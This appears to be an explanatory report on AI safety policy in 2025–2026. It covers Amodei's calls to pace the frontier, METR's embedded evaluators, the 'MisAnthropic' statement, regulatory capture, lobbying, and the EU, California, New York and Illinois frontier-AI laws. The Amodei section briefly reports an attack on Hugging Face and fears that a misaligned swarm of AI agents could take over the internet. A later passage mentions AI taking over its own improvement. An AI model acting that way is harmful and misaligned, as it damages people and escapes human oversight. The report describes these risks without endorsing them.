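President Trump has since rejected a slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said in September, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His administration agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is closer to what the signers wanted, but a hotline only tells the other country that something has gone wrong. In Congress, a proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to throttle or shut down their systems, but each company would still have no assurance that its competitors would use that ability.

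### Amodei's appeal and his promise

In September 2026 one of the signers, Amodei, combined a similar appeal with a promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the pause letter came out, because researchers couldn't have learned much about dangerous behaviour from such weak models. By 2026, he thought they could use the extra time well. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

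Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to letting evaluators in, which doesn't slow AI development. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei was therefore asking his rivals to join a slowdown that he did not promise to make alone. However, the evaluators could make a later agreement possible, because they could tell everyone whether Anthropic was keeping to it.

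Anthropic carried out the promise about a month later. On 15 October it announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The six can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in a few predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). These terms are better than usual. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that does narrower reviews for Anthropic, needs the company's permission to publish.

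It is harder to tell how much six people can check. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that those banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell sells security services, but he is probably right that six people will have to leave a lot unread. Bank examiners also work for a public authority that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish and has access because Anthropic chose to give it.

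Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objected to Amodei's whole approach in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He did not think the industry should police itself.

Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly answers this objection by proposing a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. In about four months, he had signed an appeal, made a promise, announced that his company was keeping it, and asked legislators to impose it on everyone. The last step would matter most, because a law would take away Anthropic's power to remove the evaluators.

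### The MisAnthropic statement

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published "MisAnthropic", a signed statement against Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, the day before its shares began trading. Amodei had signed the centre's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI three years earlier.

The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI, even though the company warns that such AI could concentrate power and that people could lose control of it. It says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its commitments and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The National counted at least 80 signers, including Max Tegmark and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026)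 also names the psychologist Steven Pinker, the law professor Laurence Tribe, and the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow.

The claim about weakened commitments is largely correct, since Anthropic had in February dropped its general promise to pause. According to ABC Color, the signers also say the company did this quietly, which is unfair because Anthropic announced the change and explained it at length. The claim about racing also has some support. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, Anthropic's filing for the share sale describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and presents this as a possible competitive advantage.

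The signers agreed on very little else. They included Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development, and Tegmark, who wants to prohibit superintelligence. Someone who thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger and someone who thinks it adds to the danger can both call the company hypocritical. Some signers also had ties to Anthropic's competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI. As Exame points out, the statement criticises Anthropic's conduct and reports no tests of its models, so it is not evidence that Claude is more dangerous than other systems.

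Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. It had faced similar criticism in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported its response then, which was that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That could well be true, but it doesn't answer the accusation, because a company can be more careful than its rivals and still be reckless.

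### Whether warnings serve regulatory capture

The phrase "self-serving regulation" is a version of the charge of regulatory capture, made most prominently by David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he attacked proposals for a body to test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) is partisan but quotes him at length. Sacks accepts that people may worry about losing control of AI, but argues that companies exaggerate the danger for their own ends.

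The charge that AI companies use fear as marketing is partly a claim about motives, which are hard to establish. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction, and argues that a company using fear as marketing would do the opposite. This is some evidence against the charge, although a company might also just want to control who speaks for it. The charge also doesn't explain why Yoshua Bengio, who runs a non-profit, gives the same warnings.

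Amodei and Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, recently argued about Anthropic's record. Calvin listed its weakened safety policy, huge purchases of computing power and lobbying. Amodei listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting export controls, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He added that someone could find an ulterior motive for each decision. That is true, and it is a good reason to examine what a proposed rule would do instead of why a company supports it.

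A rule favors large companies over small ones if its costs are mostly fixed. If compliance costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion pays 0.01% of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million pays 5%. Executives who sincerely fear a catastrophe could therefore still end up with a law that protects them from newcomers. Legislators can avoid this by exempting small companies, as most of the frontier AI laws passed so far do.

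Capture can also mean too little regulation. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for "How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?", a study of industry influence in the United States. The experts worried mainly that companies would secure no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasised certain goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing what policymakers talk about), and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. An executive's warning about extinction can help set an agenda. However, the study records what a small group of experts believed and doesn't measure whether companies changed any law.

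OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on many issues besides AI, spent over $24 million in 2024. Federal lobbying records list the bills and subjects that lobbyists discussed, but not the positions they took.

Other documents fill in some of that gap. In June 2023, weeks after Altman signed the statement on extinction risk, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had privately asked European officials for lighter rules, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. In October 2025 the industry was pressing Congress for preemption, a federal law that would override state AI laws, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. Most of this lobbying was for fewer rules, which fits what Wei's experts feared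 much better than it fits Sacks's theory.

Sacks's theory fits Anthropic better than it fits its competitors. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to refuse to sign the letter on open-weight models, and restrictions on free models would help a company that charges for access to its own. Anthropic says it has never advocated banning them. A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress would also have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than no bill, given how much state law it would have removed. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei opposed broad preemption in his November essay. A legislator can judge a bill by comparing it with the state laws it would replace, without deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

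### How promises became law in Europe

The EU turned voluntary safety frameworks into law through the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The details of how to do this are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts, with Bengio as one of the chairs, drafted the code with comments from companies, academics and campaigners. The European Commission published the final version in July 2025.

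The code's safety chapter closely follows what companies had promised at Seoul. Each company that signs must write a framework, decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. The code also requires outside evaluation in many cases.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they have to obey the AI Act either way. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other companies must show it by other means. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies still write their own frameworks, but the Commission can now decide that a framework is inadequate.

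OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. It had agreed to similar safety measures at Seoul, when no regulator could hold it to them. Its complaint also covered parts of the code unrelated to extreme risk, so its refusal doesn't show that the Seoul promise was insincere.

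### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, relies even more on what companies write. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties cover only those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it, including a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

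The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company is following its framework, so officials don't have to rely on general consumer law to punish a company that misdescribes its safety work.

Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, and SB 53 leaves out that bill's most demanding parts, including compulsory audits, the ability to shut a model down and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. SB 53 draws on the report Fei-Fei Li helped lead for Newsom. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that met European or federal standards as complying with California's.

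SB 53 also gives employees some of what *A Right to Warn* called for. Large developers must set up an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and may not punish staff who use it or go to the authorities. However, these protections cover only employees whose work involves managing serious safety risks, so others who notice a problem have to rely on other laws.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 in a tougher form than the final law. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that the technology industry fiercely opposed the bill, and the industry's political funds were expected to campaign against its sponsor, Alex Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill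 in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it much closer to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic said they supported the revised version but also asked for a federal law.

The table shows what happened to four practices that developers had previously followed voluntarily, if at all.

| Practice | EU code and AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework | Required | Required, and the developer must follow it | Required |
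| Report on each new frontier model | To the EU's AI Office | To the public | To the public |
| Report serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Hold back a model that is too risky | Required under the code | Only if the developer's own framework says so | The changes removed the ban |

In 2026 Illinois followed with its own frontier safety law, SB 315. In a letter of 4 September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind the three strongest state laws urged developers to agree voluntarily to slow down together, and wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. A state can make a company publish its plans, but it can't easily make companies across the country agree on a pace, and it has no power over companies in China.

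### Whether commitments prepare the way for law or delay it

Voluntary commitments gave legislators a model for regulation. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and by January 2026 California required large developers to have one. Companies could hardly argue that such a document was impossible to produce. Experts also contributed by calling, in the *Science* paper, for companies to make commitments until regulation was in place.

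Company practice may soon shape federal law as well. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal system that would copy recent and pending state laws, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The same month, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended going beyond the California and New York laws by requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluators. Anthropic was already publishing risk reports, so its rivals would have had more to change. Anthropic therefore has an interest in the proposal, but regulators could also see how the reports work before making them compulsory.

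A law built on companies' own documents can also make those documents weaker. Calvin complains that Anthropic created a separate "frontier compliance framework", weaker than its main policy, with no binding provisions on models it uses only internally. If a company has to obey whatever it writes for the state, its lawyers will advise it to write less. The EU is partly protected against this because the Commission can reject an inadequate framework. California's attorney general can punish a company for breaking its framework, but has much less power over a company that follows an undemanding one.

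In 2023, companies agreed to follow the White House commitments until regulations replaced them. Three years later there was still no general federal law, and the next president was announcing new commitments. This is the best evidence that commitments delay law, but it is doubtful that they caused the delay, because Congress has also failed to pass laws on much older problems, such as online privacy. Commitments seem to have helped most where legislators already wanted to act. Legislators who didn't want to act could cite the commitments instead of passing a law.

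The promise to stop has fared worst. Developers made it at Seoul, and the EU wrote a version into its code. In the United States, Newsom vetoed one bill that would have required companies to hold back unreasonably dangerous models, and Hochul had the same requirement removed from another. Four leading developers then weakened or withdrew their pledges to pause. American legislators have waited too long to write into law what companies were offering, and would now have to impose the requirement on companies that no longer want it.
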